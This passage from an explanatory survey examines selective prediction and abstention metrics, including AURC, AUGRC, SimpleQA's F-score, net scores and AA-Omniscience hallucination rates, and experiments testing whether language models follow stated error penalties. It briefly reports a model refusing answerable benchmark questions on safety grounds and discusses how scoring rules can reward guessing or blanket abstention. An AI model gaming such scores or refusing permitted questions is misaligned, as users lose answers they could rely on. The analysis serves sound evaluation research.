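If either ability improves while the other stays the same, AUGRC improves too. (On ten cases, the formula gives 0.105 and 0.135. The averages in the table are each 0.015 higher because they move in steps of a whole case.)

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets. On five of the datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which scores were in the top three. On CIFAR-10, AURC ranked one method above another that was better both at classifying images and at recognising its errors. Both methods' most confident errors involved images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. AURC may therefore exaggerate the effect of mistakes in the test itself.

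Some later work still prefers AURC. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) uses *excess AURC* because AUGRC gives less weight to errors at low coverage. Excess AURC is the AURC minus the area that a perfect ordering of the same labels would have. This is meant to isolate the ability to recognise errors, but Traub and colleagues note that the result still depends on accuracy. In the malware study, rankings by excess AURC and AUGRC had a correlation of 0.91. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) reached the same conclusions with AURC and AUGRC, so the choice between them doesn't always matter.

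Other recent papers also measure how a system performs at a specific target. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) reports coverage at several maximum risks, as well as an AURC adjusted for the overall error rate. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) combines excess AURC with the average gap between the risk a user requests and the risk the system achieves.

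None of these error-rate measures accounts for how serious each error is. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have identical AURCs while one makes more serious errors, and that AURC can even rank a system higher when it is worse once seriousness is counted. For instance, A's curve would be the same whether its confident error was a missed tumour or a false alarm.

A clinic that knows the highest risk it can accept should compare coverage at that risk, since neither area describes its operating point. For a general comparison, the full curve is more informative than any summary. If a benchmark needs a single figure, AUGRC is usually the better choice, unless the benchmark's users care most about errors at low coverage.

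### What happens when the data change

A guarantee on the error rate can fail if the new cases differ from those used to set the cut-off. Suppose an automated assistant accepts 80% of the requests it can handle and gets 2% of those wrong. It also accepts 20% of the requests it can't handle, and gets all of those wrong. If it can't handle 6.25% of requests, its error rate on accepted requests is 3.6%. If that share rises to 30%, the error rate rises to 11.5%, although the assistant treats each kind of request as before.

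*Available Guardrails* (2026) measured this effect on CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant. When 30% of requests were outside the assistant's scope, an outdated cut-off gave 75.3% precision (the share of accepted cases that were right). Correcting for the exact new mix raised precision to 93.5% but reduced coverage to 45.5%.

The problem is harder if similar requests start to need different answers, because the requests give no sign of the change. When this kind of change affected 5% of the data, recalibrating with new labels restored precision to 91.3% but roughly halved coverage. At 10%, the recalibrated system rejected every request. Monitoring was slow and mostly missed a 2.5% change within 2,000 checks. An operator who relies on a guarantee therefore has to keep labelling new cases and accept that some errors will get through before a change is detected.

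### When rejection hurts some groups

Rejecting uncertain cases can lower the overall risk while raising it for some people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that looks for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so the program may learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It would then miss the fluid in patients without a tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

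The table shows how this could work for 1,000 invented patients, 100 of whom have fluid but no tube.

| Patients | Errors with no rejections | Errors among accepted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid but no tube | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Everyone else | 74 of 900 (8%) | 14 of 700 (2%) |
| All patients | 134 of 1,000 (13%) | 54 of 760 (7%) |

Rejecting uncertain cases nearly halves the overall risk but makes the program less accurate for patients without a tube, because it is often confident when it is wrong about them. Jones and colleagues count confidence as positive for correct labels and negative for wrong ones. They prove that if these values form a symmetrical bell curve, rejecting uncertain cases raises accuracy for a group that starts above 50% and lowers it for a group that starts below.

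Jones and colleagues tested classifiers on five datasets of images and text, and overall accuracy rose on all of them as coverage fell. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the group with the lowest accuracy did even worse. That group was typically blond men, who were rare in the training data. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, all groups improved but the gap widened. When coverage fell from 100% to 50%, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. Results for the worst groups on the other three datasets were mixed.

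As a partial remedy, Jones and colleagues trained classifiers to do as well as possible on their worst group. This made accuracy more equal across groups before any rejections, and rejecting uncertain cases then helped the worst groups too. However, this method requires group labels for the training examples, which aren't always available.

A classifier can also answer more often for some groups than for others. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), classifiers tend to be less certain about under-represented groups, so abstention can widen existing disparities. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, measured both effects on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds. One classifier answered 81.9% of cases overall but only 59.9% in the group it rejected most. Its risk was 7.3% overall and 25.7% in the worst group. In another test,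 lowering the target coverage from 90% to 70% reduced the overall risk from 37.2% to 34.7% but raised the worst group's from 73.0% to 78.6%.

A different confidence score reduced the first classifier's coverage gap from 22 points to 4, but raised its overall risk to 9.2%. On a second dataset, the same change raised the risk in the worst group by 5.4 to 6.6 points across three classifiers. Sahoo and colleagues point out that adding random noise to the confidence scores can narrow a coverage gap, so a fairer score should at least do better than noise. One of the three classifiers on the second dataset failed this test.

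Sahoo and colleagues recommend reporting coverage and risk together for each group. Otherwise, a group's risk may look low only because the classifier declined to classify most of its members.

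## Scoring abstention in factual tests of language models

A chatbot usually gives one reply to each question and no confidence score, so its replies show only one point on its risk-coverage curve. Three counts describe that point: the questions it got right (C), the ones it got wrong (W) and the ones it left unanswered. They add up to the number of questions (N), and the number attempted (A) is C + W. Several well-known tests record all three counts but combine them in different ways.

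### SimpleQA's F-score

SimpleQA reports accuracy, C/N, and the share correct among attempted questions, C/A. For a single figure, Wei and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the two, which they call the F-score. The harmonic mean of two numbers is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so

F = 2 / (N/C + A/C) = 2C / (N + A)

Ana answered 60 of the 100 questions on a quiz and got 45 right, so her F-score is 90/160, or 56%. Ben can no longer score well by answering one easy question and stopping, because that gives him an F-score of 2/101, or 2%.

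To find the threshold, suppose a system is about to leave a question unanswered, although its best answer has probability p of being right. If it answers, A rises by 1 whatever happens, and C rises by p on average. Answering therefore improves the expected score when

2(C + p) / (N + A + 1) > 2C / (N + A)

This simplifies to p > C / (N + A), so a guess helps whenever its chance of success exceeds half the system's current F-score. For Ana the threshold is 28%. Answering all 40 of her blanks would raise her expected score to 57% if she had a 30% chance on each, but lower it to 55% if she had a 25% chance.

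The F-score rewards a guess, on average, whenever its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F-score. Wei and colleagues warn that the measure encourages a model to guess when it is at least 50% sure, and they prove that a chance above 50% is always enough. A much smaller chance is usually enough too, because the threshold reaches 50% only for a model with a perfect score. In their 2024 tests, GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4%, so it could expect to raise its score with any answer that had more than a 19% chance of being right. For Claude 3 Haiku, which scored 8.2%, the threshold was 4%.

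The F-score therefore penalizes guessing least in the weakest models, although their false answers do no less harm than those of stronger models. It acts like a penalty of F / (2 − F) points per wrong answer, which is 0.24 for GPT-4o and can never exceed 1.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, kept the formula but cut the questions from 4,326 to 1,000. They removed wrong and ambiguous answers and near-duplicate questions, including most of the 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They also changed the grading so that a reply listing several candidates without choosing one counts as unanswered. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) uses the same grades and F-score, so it has the same moving threshold.

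Two models with the same F-score can behave very differently, as these results from Haas and colleagues show. The values for wrong answers and the last column are calculated from their figures.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered | F-score | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3% | +2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 69.1% | 3.1% | 28.2% | −41.3 |

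Gemini 2.5 Flash gave over four times as many wrong answers, and its extra correct answers made up for them almost exactly.

Wei and colleagues suggested penalizing errors as an alternative without the loophole, but acknowledged that the size of the penalty would be somewhat arbitrary. With a penalty of 9, a model must be right on more than 90% of its attempts to score above zero, and none of the models they tested was that accurate. A year later, Haas and colleagues tested 13 models, none of which was right on more than 56% of its attempts, so all of them would have scored below zero even with a penalty of 3.

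### Net scores and the system that says nothing

Anthropic uses a penalty of 1 for wrong answers in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, defines the *net score* as correct minus incorrect answers. An abstention therefore counts as zero, and answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being correct is above 50%. On 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's internal test of difficult questions, Mythos Preview answered 60.1% correctly and abstained on 12.9%. The remaining 27.0% were wrong, which gives a net score of about 33.

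A model's net score can stay about the same when it abstains less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often on factual questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score is slightly lower, though within the margin of error. If the two models did equally well on the questions both attempted, slightly under half of the newer model's extra answers were correct. The newer model would score higher on accuracy alone, but clearly lower with a penalty of 3 for each incorrect answer.

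Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use the same points for 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. Their index is

100 × (C − W) / N

The score runs from −100 to 100. The instructions state that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but they omit the number of points deducted for an error. An answer that is accurate but has the wrong level of detail, such as "25" when the correct figure is 24.8, counts as partially correct and earns zero. A model that is unsure of the decimals can therefore round the figure instead of risking a point.

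A system can also avoid every loss by never answering. Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues initially tested scored above zero, so always abstaining would have earned fourth place. They list this as a limitation, but note that no real model did it, and that even the model that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest deducting half a point for each error as a possible remedy. GPT-5, which got 39% right and about 49% wrong, would then rise from about −10 to +14, above the score for never answering. But the confidence needed to justify a guess would also fall from 50% to 33%, which would encourage more guessing.

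The score may be reasonable even though it ranks a system that never answers fourth. If one false answer cancels the benefit of one true answer, users would have been better off without replies from 33 of the 36 models on these questions. The result is much weaker evidence about ordinary use, because Jackson and colleagues chose questions that only an expert would know and checked that they were hard for leading models. The same models might score well above zero on the questions people usually ask. Lowering the penalty for false answers would understate their harm and hide the effect of question difficulty.

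### The hallucination rate

Jackson and colleagues also report a *hallucination rate*, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to get right:

hallucination rate = W / (N − C)

GPT-5's rate of 81% is the share of wrong answers among the 61% of questions it didn't get right, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly. The share of its attempted answers that were false was lower than 81%, at about 56%, leaving partial answers aside.

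Used alone, this measure rewards abstaining even when a model is certain of the answer. A system with 40 right, 10 wrong and 50 unanswered has a rate of 10/(10 + 50), or 16.7%. If it answers one more question correctly, its rate rises to 10/59, or 16.9%, because fewer questions remain in the denominator. If it answers that question wrongly instead, the rate rises to 11/60, or 18.3%. Answering can never lower the rate, and a system that always abstains gets a perfect 0%.

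An earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. A model that small probably knows few of the answers, but it almost never gave a false one.

### How the winner changes with the measure

The table compares three invented systems on the same 100 questions. The guesser gets 50 right and 45 wrong and leaves 5 unanswered. The careful system gets 40 right and 10 wrong and leaves 50 unanswered. The near-silent system gets 5 right and none wrong and leaves 95 unanswered.

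| Measure | Answer if the chance of being right is above | Guesser | Careful | Near-silent | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0% | 50% | 40% | 5% | Guesser |
| Share correct when attempted | The current share | 53% | 80% | 100% | Near-silent |
| F-score | Half the current F-score | 51% | 53% | 10% | Careful |
| Net score (penalty of 1) | 50% | 5 | 30 | 5 | Careful |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Never answer | 90% | 17% | 0% | Near-silent |
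| Penalty of 3 | 75% | −85 | 10 | 5 | Careful |
| Penalty of 9 | 90% | −355 | −50 | 5 | Near-silent |

Each system ranks first on at least one measure, so each developer could truthfully advertise a win. The guesser ties with the near-silent system on the net score, even though the guesser gave 45 false answers and the near-silent system gave none.

A reader can use the three counts to work out which system scores best at any penalty. The guesser gets 10 more right than the careful system and 35 more wrong, so it is ahead only if the penalty is below 10/35, or about 0.29. The careful system gets 35 more right than the near-silent one and 10 more wrong, so it stays ahead until the penalty reaches 3.5. Those penalties correspond to thresholds of 22% and 78%.

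The near-silent system wins at a penalty of 9 because the careful system is right on only 80% of its attempts and needs 90% to break even. But like Ana, the careful system chose its answers without knowing the penalty, and it might have won by giving only its surest ones. Applying a new penalty to old counts shows how well a system's actual behaviour suits that penalty, not the best the system could have done.

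Combining two flawed measures doesn't necessarily remove their flaws. Artificial Analysis ranks models by an overall Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the AA-Omniscience test 15 of the index's 100 points, with 10 for accuracy and 5 for the hallucination rate subtracted from 100%. A system that never answers therefore gets 5 points. The guesser earns 5 for accuracy and 0.5 for its hallucination rate, and the near-silent system earns 0.5 and 5, so they tie again at 5.5. The careful system gets 8.2.

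The threshold under this combination also depends on a system's other results. On a long test, with accuracy a and hallucination rate h, it is

1 / (2(1 − a) + (1 − h))

The threshold is 34% for the near-silent system, 49% for the careful one and 91% for the guesser. A bold model with high accuracy therefore has a strong incentive to abstain, while a quiet model that knows little has an incentive to answer more. These incentives push both towards moderate behaviour, but the thresholds do not depend on how much harm an error would do.

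### What current models score

Scores on AA-Omniscience have risen quickly. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8 when the test appeared in November 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro soon reached 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes that score mainly to the model's accuracy, which was 14 points higher than that of Grok 4, the previous leader in accuracy. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the questions with a set of 3,000, leaving out those that had become too easy, and renamed the index the net score. Most models scored lower on the new set, but the leader now has 54.

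The two models below illustrate the choice between higher accuracy and less guessing. Artificial Analysis reports net scores for both models, the hallucination rate for Gemini 4 Carbon, and the accuracy for Claude Fable 5.1. The figures marked "about" are calculated from these.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
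| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 70% | about 22% | 46 |

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly from memory, and the hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but when it doesn't know the answer it usually gives a wrong one, whereas Gemini 4 Carbon usually abstains or gives a partial answer. A user who can easily check every reply might prefer Claude Fable 5.1, but one who can't should prefer Gemini 4 Carbon.

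The two models would score equally if a wrong answer lost just over half a point. This is close to the penalty for wrongly explaining an unfamiliar acronym, so the two models would be about equally useful for that. At the 99-point penalty for misstating an elevator's weight limit, both would score far below a system that never answered, unless they became much more cautious.

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the current leaderboard, 4%. Its net score isn't among the top three, so its accuracy can't be above about 48%, well below Claude Fable 5.1's. Different models also led on accuracy and hallucination rate in an earlier version of the leaderboard, where Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate, at 57%, and a version of Grok 4.20 as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%.

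The hallucination rate can rise without an increase in false answers. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% of questions right and about 31% wrong in 2025, which gives a hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of all questions it didn't get right) of about 49%. Claude Fable 5.1 has a higher rate but answers a smaller share of questions wrongly, because it gets far more of them right. The question sets differ, so this comparison is only rough. A higher rate can also reflect more guessing. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5's rate rose to 50% because it answers more often when it is unsure.

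A model with low accuracy can also be useful if its hallucination rate is low. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% of the original questions right, but its hallucination rate was 26%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such models may suit systems with search tools, since a model that detects a gap in its knowledge can look up the answer. Haas and colleagues found that models with tools answered the questions in their test almost perfectly. A user therefore loses little when a model abstains, as long as the abstention triggers a search.

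Safety filters complicate the count of unanswered questions. A model may refuse a biology question that it could answer correctly, because its developer considers the subject dangerous. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam. The model ranked at or near the top of several tests when another Claude model answered the refused questions in its place, but much lower when testers counted refusals as failures. The published results for Claude Fable 5.1 also include such substitute answers. Testers who want to measure how well a model identifies questions it can't answer should count safety refusals separately.

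### Questions that have no answer

Every question in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience has a correct answer, so giving that answer is always better than abstaining. *AbstentionBench*, which Kirichenko and colleagues built from 20 datasets and used to test 20 models, also includes questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some of these have no known answer. Others leave out necessary details, such as a question about "the elevator's weight limit" that doesn't identify the elevator. A question may also rest on a false premise, call for a subjective judgement or depend on information that has gone out of date.

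Adding unanswerable questions to a test can make abstaining worthwhile even under binary grading. Suppose a tenth of the questions have no answer, a model can't tell which ones, and abstaining on them earns a point. Abstaining then earns 0.1 points on average. Answering earns 0.9 × p, where p is the chance of being right if the question does have an answer, so the model should abstain if p is below about 11%. But this incentive disappears when a question clearly has an answer. For example, a model that recognises that a stranger must have a birthday should still guess the date.

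A test with only unanswerable questions would have the opposite fault and give full marks to a system that always abstains. Designers need to mix answerable and unanswerable questions and report separately how often a model abstains on each. Otherwise, a model that detects false premises could get the same score as one that just abstains often.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that larger models were hardly any better at abstaining. They also found that models became worse at it after tuning for step-by-step reasoning, even in mathematics and science, the subjects such tuning is meant to improve. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), which cites a similar finding by Song, Shi and Zhao, offers a partial explanation. Its experiments suggest that reasoning models have some internal sign that a problem can't be solved but often fail to abstain. The paper also proposes a way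 to make them abstain more reliably.

If that explanation is right, better incentives could help, because the models already have the information they need. But recognising an impossible problem is a different skill from recognising that one has forgotten an obscure date. A careful reader can often spot a contradiction in a mathematics problem, whereas the wording of a SimpleQA question doesn't show whether a particular model knows the answer. *AbstentionBench* and tests like SimpleQA therefore can't replace each other.

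### One index or three counts

Wei and colleagues argue that a single figure is very useful even when it is imperfect. Leaderboards have to sort models by some measure, and developers need a target. If a test's designer publishes only the three counts, other people will choose a headline figure, and many will choose accuracy, as has happened with SimpleQA. The three invented systems also show how easily developers could pick whichever measure puts their own model first, and an index fixed in advance prevents this.

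The argument against relying on an index is that it imposes one view of how bad an error is. The net score subtracts as much for a false answer as it adds for a true one, which is too strict for questions about acronyms and far too lenient for questions about elevators. An index can also hide differences between subjects. In the original AA-Omniscience results, Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. An index can hide differences between abilities too. Among the open models that Jackson and colleagues compared, larger ones were generally more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates.

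The three counts let readers apply a penalty that suits their own use, and publishing them takes no extra work because the grader has already recorded them. But readers can rank two systems without choosing a penalty only when one has at least as many right answers as the other and no more wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 don't meet this condition, so their ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer.

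A test designer can publish both a single index and a table of counts. The index should use a fixed, stated penalty for wrong answers, because the thresholds for answering under the F-score and the mixture in the Intelligence Index shift with each model's results. The table should list correct, wrong and unanswered questions, with separate columns for partial answers and safety refusals. It should also include a row for a system that never answers, so that readers can see which models score higher than that system at the chosen penalty.

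## Checking whether a language model follows a stated penalty

If a tester applies a penalty without telling the model, the results can't show whether the model would have been more cautious had it known. The prompts in AA-Omniscience, for instance, don't state how many points are deducted for an error. Kalai and colleagues propose putting the scoring rule in the question itself. They call such a question an *open rubric*, and a question without the rule a *closed rubric*. A tester can then ask the same question with different penalties to see whether the model becomes more cautious as the penalty rises.

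In their experiment, Kalai and colleagues added a line in brackets after each question. For a threshold of 75%, it began "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and continued "Abstention is scored at 75% correct". Giving this credit for abstaining is equivalent to a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer. The line includes both the threshold and the credit, so the model doesn't have to work out one from the other. For a penalty of zero, they instead used a line instructing the model never to abstain and to guess if unsure.

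Some testers already state a penalty of zero. When the research group Epoch AI runs the *SimpleQA Verified* test from Haas and colleagues, it tells the model in the prompt that the test is a guessing game with "no penalty for being wrong".

### How four models responded to the rule

Kalai and colleagues wanted to know which kind of test would encourage a developer to adopt a safeguard against wrong answers. In February 2026 they gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The safeguard was the consistency check mentioned earlier, in which a model answers twice, compares the two answers itself and abstains if they disagree. (The guide to the code, *Reproducing the experiments*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5, so anyone repeating the test should confirm the version.)

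Without a stated rule, a model's answers can't depend on the penalty, so the researchers collected them once and rescored them for each penalty. They had to ask every question again at each threshold when the rule was stated. The table shows the average score per question, counting abstentions as zero.

| Model | Consistency check | No rule stated, penalty 0 | No rule stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, penalty 0 | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
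|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | No | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | No | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

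The first column of scores is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers, which fell from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 47% to 15% for Grok 4. A developer judged on accuracy would therefore have reason to reject the check, even though it removed about two-thirds of these two models' errors. When the question stated the rule, the check raised every score in the table, and Kalai and colleagues found the same at penalties of 3 and 9.

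However, the check also raised scores at a penalty of 1 when the models saw no rule, so a developer would have reason to adopt it even if the penalty were hidden. The open rubric reversed the result only at a penalty of zero. Abstaining could earn nothing there, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of withholding both. Kalai and colleagues can fairly reply that a model can switch between these procedures only if it knows the penalty. But the gain of 1 or 2 percentage points at zero comes from having a second attempt, not from better judgement about when to abstain.

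Stating the rule also helped models that didn't use the check. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5, which had left about a third of the questions unanswered, improved its accuracy from 37% to 46% when the rule called for guessing.

With one exception, the models also abstained more as the threshold rose, but they did not abstain enough. The next table gives their scores without the check at the two highest penalties, as Moon reproduces them. A model that never answered would have scored zero.

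| Model | Penalty 3 (threshold 75%) | Penalty 9 (threshold 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

Gemini 3 Pro scored −1.50 at a penalty of 9, so it must have answered between 17% and 25% of all questions wrongly, even though its instructions were to abstain unless it was 90% sure. Kalai and colleagues conclude that all four models were strongly overconfident.

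### What following a threshold requires

Overconfidence is only one possible reason for a negative score. Ana might lose points on an exam with a 75% threshold because she doesn't realise she can leave blanks, because she pays no attention to the 75%, or because she is sure of answers that are wrong. Moon sets out the corresponding requirements for a model:

1. Abstaining must be a reply that the model is able and willing to give.
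2. The model must compare the threshold with a probability that its answer is correct.
3. That probability must be accurate enough to be useful, and the model must act on it.

Moon tested these requirements on openly published models. The main group was 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3), taken from three stages of their post-training. Moon also tested eight other models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The test used short factual questions from the TriviaQA and PopQA datasets, and the rule was worded the same way as in the four-model experiment.

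At a threshold of 75%, all 12 versions scored below a model that always abstains. They also got only 35% to 61% of the answers right when instructed never to abstain. A negative score alone therefore can't show whether a model lacks knowledge or decides poorly when to answer.

### Naming the reply and changing the threshold

To test whether abstaining was an available reply, Moon added one line to the prompt: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." At a threshold of 75%, this raised the average abstention rate of the 12 versions from 20% to 91%. The table compares this effect with that of changing the threshold.

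| Model | Without the line: 50% | 75% | 90% | With the line: 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 24% | 20% | 19% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, released version | 80% | 70% | 68% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 17% | 19% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 16% | 14% | 38% | 40% | 41% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40% | 36% | 37% | 97% | 98% | 98% |

A model that follows the rule should never abstain less as the threshold rises. But without the extra line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered average abstention by 5.5 percentage points. With the line, the same change lowered it by 0.8 points, so the threshold had almost no effect. A tester who looked only at the 91% might miss this and conclude that the models had become suitably cautious.

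Abstention was already at 93%, so it had little room to rise. But with the line, four of the other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions, and a higher threshold raised their rates by at most 3.4 points. The line also raised abstention from 4% to 54% when the prompt stated no scoring rule.

The line names a way to abstain and restricts the form of the reply. Results from Moon's other prompts suggest that naming a way to abstain matters more. Asking only for a few words lowered abstention at the 75% threshold to 9%. Telling models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, without a threshold or format restriction, produced 55% abstention. Two paraphrases of the 75% rule gave 35% and 10%, so rewording the rule changed abstention far more than making its threshold much stricter.

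A model can also score above zero without following the stated threshold. OLMo 2 32B scored +0.33 at a threshold of 75%, well above the score for always abstaining, but its abstention rate hardly changed between thresholds and just happened to suit this one.

### Testing decisions for consistency

Suppose Ana leaves a question blank when the threshold is 50%, then answers it when the threshold is 90%. If her estimate of her chances hasn't changed, at least one of these decisions breaks the rule. Moon looked for such reversals by giving the models the same questions at thresholds of 50%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 99%.

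On average, the 12 versions reversed themselves on 13.5% of questions. The share ranged from 1.4% for an early version of OLMo 2 to 40.1% for the released OLMo 3. The tester doesn't need to know how confident a model was, or even whether its answers were right. But the test assumes that stating a stricter threshold doesn't change the model's confidence, and some reversals may come from unstable decisions rather than a misunderstanding of the rule.

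A model can also pass the test without following the rule. The OLMo 2 versions had few reversals because they answered nearly every question at every threshold. With the "I abstain" line, reversals became rare in most versions because those versions declined nearly every question. Declining this often would be correct for a model that gave every answer less than a 50% chance of being right. But a well-calibrated model would not have done so, since Moon could identify many questions on which the models were right more often than not.

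### Supplying the probability

A model might ignore the threshold because it has no probability to compare the threshold with. Moon therefore showed each version a question, its own earlier answer and a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%." The prompt then stated the rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain.

If the stated probability is 70%, the model should give the answer when the threshold is 50% and withhold it when the threshold is 90%. If the stated probability is 40% or 95%, the model should make the same decision under both thresholds. Moon calculated how much more the tendency to answer changed when the decision should change than when it shouldn't. A model that followed the rule exactly would score 1, and one that ignored the threshold would score 0. The 12 versions averaged 0.037.

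This measure is strict, because a model that switches gradually scores below 1 even if it switches in the right place. Moon therefore also estimated the stated probability at which each version was equally likely to answer or abstain. For the released OLMo 3, this probability was 55% at a threshold of 50%, 64% at 75% and 68% at 90%, so it rose by 13 points when it should have risen by 40.

Some models may have discounted the supplied probability. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave about as much weight to their own judgement of the answer as to that probability. The Tulu 3 versions could apply the rule to some extent when Moon removed the question and asked about an unspecified quiz answer, scoring between 0.30 and 0.51. They mostly failed to apply it when shown their own answer, scoring 0.05 or less.

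A good result on this test may not carry over to ordinary questions. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, but when they had to judge their own answers with the "I abstain" line, their abstention rates rose by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points between thresholds of 50% and 90%.

### Whether models decline the right questions

To test the remaining requirement, a tester can compare the questions a model declines with the same number of questions that have the lowest confidence scores. Moon used P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, as the score. For every 100 questions the models declined under the original wording, they withheld about 7 more correct answers than they would have if they had declined the questions with the lowest P(True).

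This suggests that the models had information about their answers that they didn't fully use, but the evidence is weak. Models sometimes change their answers when the prompt changes, and two other ways of handling those changes give differences of about 1 and 15 answers per 100. Some versions chose better than P(True) and others worse. Moon treats the comparison as a warning about measurement, not as an established fact about how models decide.

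### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can avoid relying on the model to follow the rule. In Moon's version, the model always answers, and a separate program releases the answer only if the recalibrated P(True) exceeds the threshold. Raising the threshold therefore never increases the number of answers released.

The table compares this external threshold with the models' own decisions when the prompt included the "I abstain" line. The last column uses the scale where an abstention earns the threshold value.

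| Threshold | Model decides: answered | Right, of those | External threshold: answered | Right, of those | Advantage of the external threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% | +0.067 |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% | +0.004 |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% | +0.006 |

At a threshold of 50%, the models declined many questions that were worth answering. Applying the external threshold produced over six times as many answers, and accuracy remained well above 50%. At 75%, the difference between the two policies was too small to distinguish from zero. At 90%, both scored within 0.01 of always abstaining. When Moon used P(True) to select only as many questions as the models had chosen to answer, the selected answers were not clearly more accurate than the models' own selection. The advantage at 50% therefore probably came from answering more often, not from choosing questions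 better.

These figures favour the external threshold, because Moon set it using labelled questions from the same datasets as the test. When Moon set it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the models answered 29% of questions at a threshold of 75%. The score was 0.066 below that of always abstaining, which implies that only about half of these answers were right. When Moon set it on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, it led to too many abstentions, but still did better than the models' own decisions at a threshold of 50%. Recalibration did not change how P(True) ranked the answers, so the only error was in where it put the cut-off.

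To calibrate an external threshold, a developer needs labelled questions similar to those users will ask. For OLMo 3, a threshold of 75% scored lower than always abstaining when Moon calibrated it with 100 labelled questions, and slightly higher with 200. An external threshold also requires an extra query to the model for every answer.

### How graders count abstentions

Any of these results can change with the definition of an abstention. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes using a language model as the grader. The grader can count a long reply that never commits to an answer as "not attempted", even if the tested model doesn't say that it is abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues also use a language model to decide whether a reply abstains. A simpler method is to search the reply's first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" or "not sure".

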